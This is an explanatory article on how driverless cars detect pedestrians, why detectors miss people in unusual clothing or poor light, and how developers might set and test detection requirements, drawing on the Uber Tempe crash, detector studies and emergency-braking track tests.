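# Self-driving cars that fail to detect pedestrians, and what developers must show before deploying a fleet

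## How a driverless car detects a pedestrian, and the ways it can fail

In a driverless car, hardware and software called an automated driving system do all the driving, so nobody has to watch the road. Such cars already carry paying passengers in several cities. Waymo, Google's sister company, has driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

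A driverless car has to detect each pedestrian, predict where they are going, and slow down or steer away in time. Sometimes it fails to detect a person, or detects them too late to stop. Unusual clothing, darkness, glare and fog make these failures more likely.

### Who is driving, and where

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which the standard defines as hardware and software "collectively capable of performing the entire" driving task "on a sustained basis" (quoted in ANSI, 2018). Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the car handles steering, speed or both while a human watches the road and remains responsible.

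A system's automation level depends on the job the designer gives the human, and is a poor measure of the software's skill. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as able to carry out the whole driving task to a chosen destination, yet it counts as driver assistance because a person must supervise throughout. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) still treats a driver who stops paying attention as the driver.

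SAE's levels of driving automation exclude automatic emergency braking, which brakes when it detects an imminent collision, because it acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role. In an automated driving system, however, avoiding crashes is part of the driving that the system performs.

Every automated driving system also has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and light in which its developer intends it to drive. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* treats the statement of automation level and domain as a promise to the public. In 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the cars' domain covered mapped urban and rural roads, speeds up to 45 mph, all lighting conditions, and most weather except heavy rain and snow.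 The software would not engage off a mapped route, but the human operator had to enforce the weather limits. Because the domain included night driving, Uber could not have excused a failure to detect someone after dark by saying the car was outside its domain.

### From sensor to brake

Suppose a man steps off the kerb 100 metres ahead of a car travelling at 45 mph. The car covers about 20 metres a second, so it will reach him in five seconds.

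Three kinds of sensor may detect a pedestrian. Cameras record colour, texture and outline, so they can tell a red signal from a green one, but software has to work out distance from the picture. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure the distance to thousands of points, which together give a three-dimensional shape. It doesn't need street lighting. Radar does the same with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it measures speed well and works through much of the fog and rain that blocks a camera.

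Developers disagree on whether a car needs lidar and radar as well as cameras. Uber's test car carried one lidar with a range of just over 100 metres, ten cameras, and eight radars that reached 180 metres in a narrow beam and 65 in a wide one. Waymo's current system also uses all three, with 17-megapixel cameras and fewer than half as many cameras as the previous generation (Waymo, 2026). Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone. Waymo says its mileage shows that cameras are not enough, but it has an interest in that conclusion, and its mileage includes no camera-only fleet for comparison. Nebot and Berrio Perez consider Tesla's early results in Austin, Texas, strong within a defined service area, and note that Waymo's sensors cost far more per vehicle.

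In the next step, detection, software searches the sensor data for anything that looks like an object, puts a box around it and attaches a confidence score. Classification gives the object a type, such as pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle. Uber's system also had a type called "other" for things it could not identify.

The system must also combine data from its different sensors, a step called sensor fusion. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) presents a late-fusion system for racing cars. Cameras, lidars and radars each produce their own detections, and a tracker then combines them, correcting for the delay between a measurement and its arrival. Waymo's network uses early fusion, taking in all three data streams together. Late fusion helps people investigating a failure because they can inspect each sensor's detections separately.

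Tracking links successive detections into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and type. This is important because a single detection may not show how an object is moving. When Uber's lidar first detected an object, for example, the system could not yet determine its speed. Prediction uses the track to estimate where the object will go, planning then chooses a path and speed for the car, and control turns that plan into steering and braking.

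Uber's system relied heavily on an object's type to predict its movement. It predicted that a vehicle in a lane would follow the lane. It predicted that an "other" object would stay where it was, and ignored the object unless it was already directly in the car's path. The system assumed a goal for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. For pedestrians elsewhere, it could only project the motion it had observed, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

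### When one network learns the whole chain

For two decades, the standard design was separate modules connected by hand-written rules. Many newer systems replace much of this chain with a single learned network. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla made this change in version 12 of its software, in 2024, when it replaced thousands of lines of code with one network that turns camera images into vehicle controls. Training such a network "end to end" uses errors in the final driving decision to correct every earlier stage, including those that interpret the images.

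A model trained end to end can still keep the intermediate steps. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained this way but still produces an explicit list of objects. One part fuses the sensor data quickly, another reasons more slowly about unusual scenes, and a third predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. A separate layer then checks that path. The description leaves open whether this layer can detect people independently. This matters because a check that uses the same object list cannot protect someone who is missing from it.

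The explicit list also helps with testing. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that engineers who know what was in a scene can check whether anything is missing from the list. If a network outputs only steering and speed, engineers can see that the car did not slow down, but they need another way to learn whether it failed to detect the man or detected him and drove on.

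### Five ways to fail

The distinction between those two cases is worth drawing more finely, since each failure has a different remedy.

- Never detected: the system reports nothing where the man is standing, from first approach to impact. This is a miss in the full sense, or false negative.
- Detected too late: the system reports him, but with too little road left to stop or swerve.
- Given the wrong type: the system reports an object in the right place and takes it for a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown, and so predicts the wrong movement.
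- Track lost: the system had him and then dropped him, perhaps behind a parked van, or began a new record that lacked his earlier movement.
- Detected but not acted on: the object is in the record, and the planning or braking software does not respond as it should.

Late detection is a series of misses followed by a detection. If a detector misses a pedestrian in nine images and finds them in the tenth, its miss rate is 90% counted by image and zero counted by person. A miss rate therefore means little without a definition of a miss. Neither rate measures whether the detection came early enough for the car to react.

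One failure can also cause another. Whenever Uber's software changed an object's type, it stopped using that object's earlier positions to predict its path. Misclassifying an object therefore had much the same effect as losing track of it, even though the sensors still detected it. In the Tempe crash, the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the NTSB found that it never predicted her path correctly.

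The same software shows that a system can detect danger and still delay or limit its braking. When it recognised an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. At 45 mph, a car travels 20 metres in that second. If the system then calculated that its maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision, it sounded a warning and slowed gradually; it would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. Uber changed these features after the crash. The company told investigators that it had added the delay because it feared the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist.

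### How a detector learns, and what its threshold does

A pedestrian detector learns from labeled examples rather than a written definition of a pedestrian. People draw boxes around the pedestrians in thousands of street images, and a neural network predicts where the boxes should go. A training program measures the error, adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The trained network scores how closely what it detects resembles its examples, so it tends to be worse at detecting people who look different from most of them.

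The network gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the system discards detections that score below a threshold chosen by the developer. Raising the threshold removes more false detections, such as posters, bollards and shadows, but also discards more detections of real pedestrians. The invented counts below show this effect for one detector on a test containing 1,000 pedestrians.

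| Confidence threshold | Pedestrians found | Misses | False alarms | False alarms that would cause braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 900 | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 960 | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 985 | 15 | 300 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 996 | 4 | 2,000 | 100 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.20 finds 25 more people but causes 13 more needless stops. Lowering it again to 0.05 finds only 11 more people and causes 85 more needless stops. These stops are a hazard because a following driver may run into the back of the car. Changing the threshold exchanges one kind of error for another without improving the detector, so a developer's claim to have reduced misses means little unless the developer also reports the false alarms.

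Real detectors behave similarly. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) trained 44 detectors, using four network designs and eleven training runs for each. They looked separately at the pedestrians who matter most, the 348 in the test images who were in clear view and within about 22 metres. They calculated this as the distance an emergency braking system needs at 30 km/h on a slippery road. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.01, which discards almost nothing, seven of the 44 detectors missed one of these pedestrians each, a miss rate of 0.29%.

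Setting each detector's threshold to miss the fewest nearby people produced many false alarms. Feifel and colleagues counted "ghost detections", meaning false alarms unrelated to any real pedestrian, and left out duplicate or badly placed boxes around real ones. At these thresholds, even the detector with the fewest ghosts produced 0.48 per image, or about one for every two images. The right threshold also varied widely between training runs of the same design that differed only in their random starting values, so a developer who retrains a network has to set its threshold again.

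These detectors date from 2022 and worked on single camera images, without lidar, radar or tracking, so the figures do not describe a current robotaxi. A tracker can remove many false detections by waiting for a second or third sighting before it reports an object, but the wait means that it reports some real pedestrians late.

### What driver-assistance results can show

Much of the public evidence on missed pedestrians comes from driver assistance and automatic emergency braking, because millions of cars have these systems and outsiders can buy and test one. Some of this evidence also applies to driverless cars. The camera detector in an ordinary car is trained on labelled images, much as a robotaxi's is, so if one misses pedestrians in a certain type of clothing, that is a good reason to test the other with it.

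The rates apply much less well to automated driving systems. An emergency braking system may have fewer sensors, and it backs up a driver who should already be braking, so its designer can accept some misses to keep needless stops rare. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) rule that makes the technology compulsory, covers braking for pedestrians and includes tests for false activation. One test puts a flat steel plate in the car's path, according to *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, a guide from the equipment supplier 4activeSystems. An automated driving system has no attentive driver to back it up, and it should normally have slowed down long before an emergency brake would activate.

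Supervised driving also hides failures. If a Tesla owner brakes for a pedestrian the software missed, no crash occurs, so the crash record measures the human and the software together. Tesla's robotaxis use the same family of software as its supervised cars, so the supervised record is relevant to them, but it cannot show what would have happened with nobody watching. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reported that Waymo, a competitor of Tesla, goes further and calls the idea of developing driver assistance into driverless operation a "false summit".

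Official US crash reports do not allow a direct comparison between driverless cars and privately owned cars with driver-assistance systems. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers both, and requires a report when a car hits a pedestrian and the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. But an operator of driverless cars usually has detailed recordings almost immediately, while the maker of a privately owned car may never learn of the crash unless the owner contacts it. Companies also do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the reports alone.

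## Setting the requirement: how early and how reliably a pedestrian must be detected

A developer must define adequate pedestrian detection before anyone can judge whether a car achieves it. The requirement should specify the distance by which the car must have detected a person and a limit on how many people it may fail to detect by then. Physics largely determines the distance, while setting the limit requires a decision about how much risk to accept. A common mistake in probability can make a system look millions of times safer than it is.

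### The distance a car needs to stop

A car does not slow down the instant its sensors pick up a person. The software has to process the data and decide to brake, and the brakes take time to respond. During this reaction time, t, the car keeps its speed, v, and travels v × t. It then brakes at a steady rate, a. Stopping takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car covers another v²/(2a). The developer adds a margin for measurement errors and for a gap in front of the person:

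required distance = v × t + v²/(2a) + margin

A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, travels 5.6 metres before braking and 8.8 metres while braking from 40 km/h (11.1 m/s). It therefore needs about 14 metres to stop, before any margin is added. From 72 km/h (20 m/s, or 45 mph), it travels 10 metres before braking and 28.6 metres while braking, or about 39 metres in total. The speed is 1.8 times as high, but the stopping distance is 2.7 times as long because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

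If a car travelling at 72 km/h detects a man in its path at 30 metres instead of 39, and then brakes as hard as it can, it is still doing 39 km/h when it reaches him.

Tyres grip less on a wet road. A car's maximum deceleration is roughly the friction coefficient multiplied by gravity (9.81 m/s²), so braking at 7 m/s² needs a coefficient of about 0.71. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), which analyses a car stopping at a stop sign, gives a range of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. The distances below keep the half-second reaction time but leave out the margin.

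| Road surface | Friction | Braking (m/s²) | Distance at 40 km/h | Distance at 72 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.71 | 7.0 | 14 m | 39 m |
| Wet, good grip | 0.6 | 5.9 | 16 m | 44 m |
| Wet, moderate grip | 0.4 | 3.9 | 21 m | 61 m |
| Slippery | 0.3 | 2.9 | 27 m | 78 m |

The reaction time is also open to argument. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.3 seconds from sensor to brake. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) allows one second. Classifying and tracking a person who has just come into view may take 0.4 seconds or less, but the car must also physically respond. At 72 km/h, the car travels 10 metres further before braking for each extra half second of reaction time. A developer should therefore measure the reaction time on the actual car and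 use a slow result rather than a typical one.

The formula also gives the maximum speed for a given detection range. A car that can detect people only up to 30 metres away on a wet road with moderate grip should not exceed about 48 km/h. A car also has to slow down before it reaches anything that blocks its view, such as a parked van, because no detector can find a child who is completely hidden behind it. In an example from *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions*, a car passing one metre from a large parked vehicle had to start slowing about 20 metres before reaching it.

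### Which misses matter

Feifel and colleagues used this kind of calculation to set their 22-metre braking zone. They assumed a speed of 8.33 m/s (30 km/h), a friction coefficient of 0.3 and a processing time of 0.4 seconds. The car then travels 3.3 metres during processing and 11.8 metres while braking, which they rounded up to 4 and 12. They added a 2-metre margin and the 4 metres from the car's rear axle to its front. Because the zone is measured from the rear axle, a pedestrian at its far edge is only 18 metres from the bumper.

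They then sorted the 2,549 pedestrians in their test images by what hid them, if anything. Objects such as cars, signs and plants hid 364 of them, other pedestrians hid 438, and a mixture of both hid 130. The remaining 1,617 were in clear view, 348 of them inside the braking zone and 1,269 beyond it. A developer who sorts a detector's misses this way can see whether it misses people in distant crowds or people in clear view just ahead.

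The sorting has gaps that a developer should close before relying on it. It ignores distance for anyone who is hidden, so a person half-concealed by a parked car 10 metres ahead falls outside the most critical group. It also estimates distance from a person's height in the image, assuming everyone is 1.7 metres tall, so a child of 1.1 metres must be about a third closer to count as near. The zone is suitable only for a car travelling at 30 km/h. On the same slippery road, a car travelling at 72 km/h needs 78 metres to stop.

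A braking zone needs a width as well as a length. A car travelling at 72 km/h on a dry road takes 3.4 seconds to stop, including the reaction time, and someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers 5 metres in that time. On a wet road with moderate grip, the car takes 5.6 seconds to stop and the walker covers more than 8 metres. A person standing on the pavement can therefore matter as much as one already in the road. Failing to detect someone 70 metres away, walking on a path behind a fence, is harmless as long as the car detects them before they can get in its way.

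### Why average accuracy is the wrong requirement

Developers usually compare detectors on a benchmark, a shared set of test images with a standard score. The score that Feifel and colleagues examined averages a detector's miss rate over nine settings, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. It covers pedestrians who are tall enough and visible enough in the image, most of whom are far away, and it can leave out someone standing directly in front of the car.

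Feifel and colleagues calculated a second score that covered only clearly visible people inside the braking zone and counted only ghost detections as false alarms. Their four designs ranked differently on this score. Both scores below are average miss rates over eleven training runs, so lower is better.

| Detector design | Standard score | Braking-zone score | Runs that missed someone in the zone at the lowest threshold |
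|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1 of 11 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 2.8% | 0 of 11 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 2.2% | 2 of 11 |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 1.9% | 4 of 11 |

MDLA-UP-34 had the second-best standard score and the worst score in the braking zone, but it was the only design that missed no one there once the threshold was low enough. Even a well-chosen average can be misleading, because it includes settings that a cautious developer would never use. The results in the last column may be partly due to luck, since they rest on seven misses in total, and a design that missed none of the 348 people could still have a true miss rate of nearly 1%.

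Standard scores also ignore the consequences of a miss. Kaul and colleagues point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's score as much as missing a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They calculated how hard the self-driving car would have had to brake for each missed object. In one large collection of driving data, between 70% and 84% of the misses called for less than 2 m/s², which is gentle braking. Even the remaining share overstates the danger, because their filter ignored lanes and about 90% of the missed cars they rated critical were outside the self-driving car's path.

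These results cover cars and trucks. Pedestrians can change direction in a step, so a developer can probably dismiss fewer missed pedestrians than missed vehicles as harmless. One missed person can also outweigh everything else in a scene. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a street scene in which a detector scored 100% for precision because every object it reported was real, but zero for safety because it missed a cyclist on a collision course.

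### Why ten frames are not ten chances

A car's cameras take many images, or frames, each second, so missing a pedestrian in one frame rarely matters. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, the chance of missing them in ten frames in a row would be one in ten billion (0.1^10), but only if each miss were independent of the others.

That holds only if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely. Random noise in the image causes roughly independent misses, but clothing does not, because a person wearing a coat that the detector cannot recognise is still wearing it in the next frame. If 1% of people wear something the detector never recognises, it misses that 1% however many frames it processes.

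Both descriptions can fit the same test result. Suppose a detector misses the same 1% of people in every frame, and misses everyone else at random in 9.1% of frames. Its miss rate per frame is still 10%, but its chance of missing a person ten times running is 1%, a hundred million times higher than the simple calculation gives. The correct method is to raise each person's own miss rate to the tenth power and then average over people. Averaging first underestimates the risk unless everyone is equally easy to detect. A faster camera does not help with the people the detector always misses, because it only takes more pictures of them.

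The same mistake is possible when a car has several sensors. If the camera misses 1% of people and the lidar misses 1%, together they miss one in 10,000 only if their failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by the other. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports experiments in which neural networks received different views of three-dimensional handwritten digits, and concludes that developers cannot take independence for granted even when the networks use different data. This result is a reason to measure how often cameras and lidar fail together, but it does not prove that they do, because they differ far more than two views of a digit. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that assuming independence can also undermine reliability claims that were meant to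 be cautious.

A requirement should therefore count people rather than frames, and should limit how long the car can lose sight of someone. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) supports this with simulations of a car following another vehicle. Raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only until it reached about 75%. The length of the longest gap between detections had a much larger effect on collisions.

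How long a detector can safely lose an object depends on the tracker and on the distance left. In a worked example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. For pedestrians, *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) proposes measuring how long the system takes to form a stable track, whether it keeps reporting a valid position while the detector has lost the person, and whether it recognises them as the same person afterwards.

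### How many misses to tolerate

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) start from the crash rate the developer will accept and divide it among dangerous situations. For each situation, they ask how often it arises and how often the detector would miss enough times in a row to cause a crash. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) also links perception errors to failures of the whole vehicle.

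Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer will accept one collision caused by a missed pedestrian per 100 million miles, and that its cars must brake or steer for a pedestrian once every 1,000 miles. The cars will then have 100,000 of these encounters for each accepted collision. If every miss leads to a collision, they can miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000.

Published requirements for driver assistance are far looser, since a driver is there as a backup. For example, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a simulated emergency braking system that is allowed to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, which is too many for a driverless car.

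SMIRK's requirements also limit misses across consecutive images. In 99% of five-image sequences, the system may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image. This is better than counting individual images, but a detector that never recognised 1% of people could still pass. Another rule requires the system to detect people whatever their appearance, but the simulated tests used only eight appearances, including a child and a construction worker. The system was also designed only for clear daylight and upright pedestrians.

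A useful requirement must name the conditions it covers. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) recommends listing variations in lighting, clothing and how much of a person is hidden, along with the detection range and timing limits. The tolerated miss rate should also apply to each important group (a "slice" of the test data), because a detector can have a good overall rate and still miss every pedestrian wearing a rare type of clothing.

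### A sample requirement

The example below is for a driverless car on city roads. The detection distance is the 61 metres the car needs to stop from 72 km/h on a wet road with moderate grip, plus a 2-metre margin, rounded up. The half-second reaction time starts only once the system has a stable track of the pedestrian, so that slow tracking does not use up braking distance. The miss rates are illustrative, and a developer would have to justify its own.

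> At speeds up to 72 km/h, on dry roads and on wet roads with a friction coefficient of at least 0.4, the system shall have a stable track of every visible pedestrian in the car's path or within 9 metres of it by the time they are 65 metres from the front bumper. If a pedestrian first comes into view closer than that, the system shall have a stable track within 0.3 seconds. It shall then report their position without a gap longer than 0.2 seconds until the car has stopped or passed them. These limits apply in daylight and at night, with or without street lighting, to adults and children who are standing, walking, running, crouching or lying down. They apply whatever the pedestrian is wearing, including black clothing, retroreflective workwear (which sends light back towards its source), and coats or costumes that hide the outline of the body. The system may fail to meet these limits for no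 more than one pedestrian in 100,000 overall, and no more than one in 10,000 for any listed combination of light, posture and clothing. It shall meet them while making no more than one needless hard stop per 10,000 miles. Where the system cannot establish a stable track by 65 metres, the car shall slow to a speed from which it can stop within the distance at which the system can establish one.

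## Why clothing and appearance cause misses

A pedestrian detector can miss someone because its neural network was trained on too few examples of their outfit, because an umbrella or costume hides the outline the network relies on, or because their clothing reflects too much or too little light back to a sensor. Most of the direct evidence comes from track tests of automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance feature.

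### Clothing that is rare in the training data

Training reduces a detector's average error, which rare outfits barely affect. If 10 of the 100,000 pedestrians in the training images wear a long yellow rain cape and the detector misses all ten, its miss rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points, so training does little to correct those misses. Nearly all the adjustments come from people in ordinary clothes, and the detector learns to rely on features they share, such as the gap between two trouser legs. The cape hides those features, so the confidence score falls below the threshold for reporting a pedestrian.

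Driving more miles does not necessarily solve the problem, because such a network learns only from labelled images. According to *Autonomous Safety in Sight* (2020), an article in the software company Ansys' magazine, one hour of driving video took about 800 hours of human work to label, so developers used only a fraction of what their cars recorded. Software can now do much of this work, but software that fails to recognise an outfit may also leave it unlabelled.

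The article also describes a failure found by Edge Case Research, a Pittsburgh company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University. A detector repeatedly found pedestrians along a city street but missed a worker at a construction site. The article attributes the miss to training data that contained nothing like the worker's neon yellow vest. It gives no counts and does not say how the company ruled out other causes, such as the worker's posture or the clutter of the site. Ansys was also selling a tool for finding such failures. The case is a good reason to test detectors on people in yellow vests, but it is weak evidence that the vest's rarity in the training data alone caused the miss.

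### An outline that no longer looks like a person

A camera network processes an image in layers. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, and later ones to combinations of these, such as a head above shoulders above two legs. An umbrella, a bulky load or a costume can hide enough of this pattern to lower the network's confidence score for a pedestrian. A human driver who sees someone in a costume still knows at once that it is a person.

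Canadian government researchers tested how 13 cars from model years 2019 to 2021 responded to changes in a pedestrian dummy's outline, in more than 1,000 track runs. They found the highest speed at which each car's emergency braking reliably avoided a standard dummy, then changed the dummy's clothing and usually repeated the test at that speed. All five cars tested with an adult dummy that had a hat, dark jacket, bag and umbrella did worse than with the standard dummy. Jacket colour made no significant difference. Two cars detected a dummy on a scooter at least as early as the standard one, perhaps because the scooter left most of the body's outline intact. Four out of five cars had more collisions when there was snow on the ground behind the adult dummy, so the outline also has to stand out from its background.

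A collision does not prove that a car failed to detect the pedestrian. When the dummy had a hat, jacket and bag but no umbrella, one car gave its collision warning earlier than in the standard test, yet hit the dummy in all five runs. The car had apparently detected something, but failed in classifying the object or deciding to brake. Each car did only some of the tests, with few repetitions, so the results are not enough to calculate a miss rate for pedestrians with umbrellas.

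In a driverless car with lidar, an unfamiliar outline may cause the software to misclassify a pedestrian rather than miss them, because the lidar still measures something solid in the road. If the software classifies the pedestrian as an unknown object, it may predict that they will stay where they are, as Uber's software did.

People can also design clothing to evade a detector, as *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (2025) demonstrated with a patterned outfit.

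### Reflective strips at night

Road workers wear retroreflective strips so that drivers notice them in the dark. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) tested whether reflective clothing also helps automatic emergency braking. The study, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, used a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. All three braking systems relied on cameras, and two also had radar.

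Each car drove at 40 km/h towards a crosswalk on a test track while an adult dummy crossed from the near or far side. The dummy wore one of four outfits: all black, black with a reflective running jacket, black with 3-centimetre reflective strips on the limbs and major joints, or all white. The researchers set the crosswalk lighting to 0, 10 or 20 lux; US federal guidance recommends 20. They tested all 24 combinations on low beams, plus two on high beams with the dummy in black and no street lighting. They ran each combination up to three times and stopped early if a car clearly responded or clearly did not.

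The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of 59, and the Subaru in 2% of 53 (one collision). The table shows the average speed reduction with low beams on, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A figure of 100% means the car stopped in time in every run.

| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
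|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
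| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The strips went on top of the black outfit, so comparing those two columns isolates their effect. Under 20 lux, adding strips cut the Mazda's average speed reduction from 84% to zero and the Honda's from 39% to zero. The Honda's results without street lighting don't show the strips' effect, because on low beams it did not slow for any outfit. With high beams, it slowed by 40% for the dummy in black.

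Without street lighting, the Mazda slowed more for the reflective jacket than for plain black, and it failed to respond to the dummy only when the reflective material was in separate strips. Reflective material alone therefore does not explain the failure. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have interpreted the strips as "a segmented form rather than a complete human form".

Reflective strips on black clothing could plausibly cause a detector to miss a pedestrian. A strip sends the headlights' light back towards the car, so a camera records it as far brighter than the cloth around it. If the camera sets its exposure for the strips, the cloth disappears into the dark background, leaving only a few bright bars. People recognise a walker from the way such bars move, but a detector that examines one image at a time cannot use that movement.

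However, this explanation is untested, because Kidd and Spivey measured the cars' movements and had no record of what the software detected. The systems might instead have detected the strips and rejected them as road signs or reflectors, which also shine brightly in headlights. Researchers could test this by replacing the strips with ordinary white tape in the same pattern. The body would still appear in segments but without the glare, so a continued failure would favour the segmented-form explanation.

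Kidd and Spivey's study shows that cars on sale could fail completely on an outfit meant to protect its wearer. The Subaru's results show that a production system from 2023 could handle it. The study covered three driver-assistance systems, too few to show how common the problem is even among ordinary cars, and Kidd and Spivey ran no statistical tests because the sample was so small.

### Tests with real safety clothing

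Real safety clothing usually has bright yellow or orange fabric between the strips, which might keep the wearer's outline whole. AAA, a US motoring club whose roadside crews wear this clothing, tested it in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). A dummy wearing a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material, which met the US ANSI Class 3 standard, crossed in front of four cars travelling at 40 km/h.

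AAA's fact sheet on the same tests, *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), reports that high-visibility clothing did no harm in daylight, when the cars avoided the dummy in 95% of runs. At night the results differed by car. The car news site Carscoops reported that a 2024 Honda Accord hit the dummy in three of five runs when it wore ordinary clothes and in all five when it wore high-visibility clothing. A 2025 Tesla Model 3 avoided the dummy in four of five runs when it wore ordinary clothes and in all five when it wore high-visibility clothing.

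Five runs per outfit are too few to measure an effect of this size. The Accord avoided the dummy twice in ten runs, both times when the dummy wore ordinary clothes. If clothing made no difference, both successes would still occur with ordinary clothes 22% of the time. The Tesla improved by only one run. The Accord result is more worrying alongside the CR-V's, since both are Hondas, although neither study shows that the two models used the same software.

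If the Accord's failure was real, bright fabric between the strips is not always enough to restore detection at night. This may be partly because fluorescent fabric gets much of its extra brightness from daylight.

### Tuning to the test dummy

Manufacturers can also tune a system too closely to the test. In IIHS's standard test at the time, both the adult and the child dummy wore a black shirt and blue trousers. A manufacturer that wants a good rating runs its car at such a dummy many times, adjusting the training images, the confidence threshold and the braking rules until the car stops. Engineers keep the adjustments that work on the dummy, including any that don't help the car stop for a real person in a long coat. Kidd and Spivey warn that the dummy's specification may encourage this kind of narrow design.

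Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, similarly complained in Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) that carmakers were doing "a great job of testing to those standards" but that performance dropped in conditions the standards didn't cover. The CR-V fits this description, since it earned IIHS's "advanced" rating in the older night test but hit the dummy in 84% of the clothing runs.

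But a car may do worse outside the standard test because the new conditions are harder. On low beams without street lighting, the CR-V did not slow even for a dummy in black, which is close to the standard outfit, so poor light explains part of its record. A better check for tuning would change something that doesn't make a person harder to detect, such as the colour of the trousers. The Canadian tests came close to this and found no significant effect from jacket colour, which suggests that those cars had not simply learned the dummy's colours, though they may have learned its shape.

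AAA wants regulators to add high-visibility clothing to their night tests (Carrier Management, 2025). That would help, but manufacturers could tune their systems to a short, published list of outfits. Testers could avoid this by choosing outfits at random from a large set and not announcing them. Developers of driverless cars need the same precaution when they rely on track dummies or a few simulated pedestrians.

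### What lidar receives from dark and reflective cloth

Lidar detects a person only when enough light from its laser pulses returns for the sensor to register. Ordinary cloth scatters each pulse in all directions, and the light that returns is proportional to the cloth's reflectivity divided by the square of the distance. The maximum range therefore grows with the square root of reflectivity, so lidar can detect cloth that reflects a quarter as much light from only half as far away.

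*A Hybrid mmWave and Camera System for Long-Range Depth Imaging* (2021) reports a lidar that detected a person out to 64 metres and a retroreflective stop sign out to about 114 metres. By the square-root rule, that lidar would detect a person only out to 32 metres if their clothes returned a quarter as much light. The sample requirement above is a stable track at 65 metres. Newer car lidars can reach further, but a quarter of the light still halves their range, so a developer should measure range with dark clothing instead of relying on the manufacturer's advertised figure.

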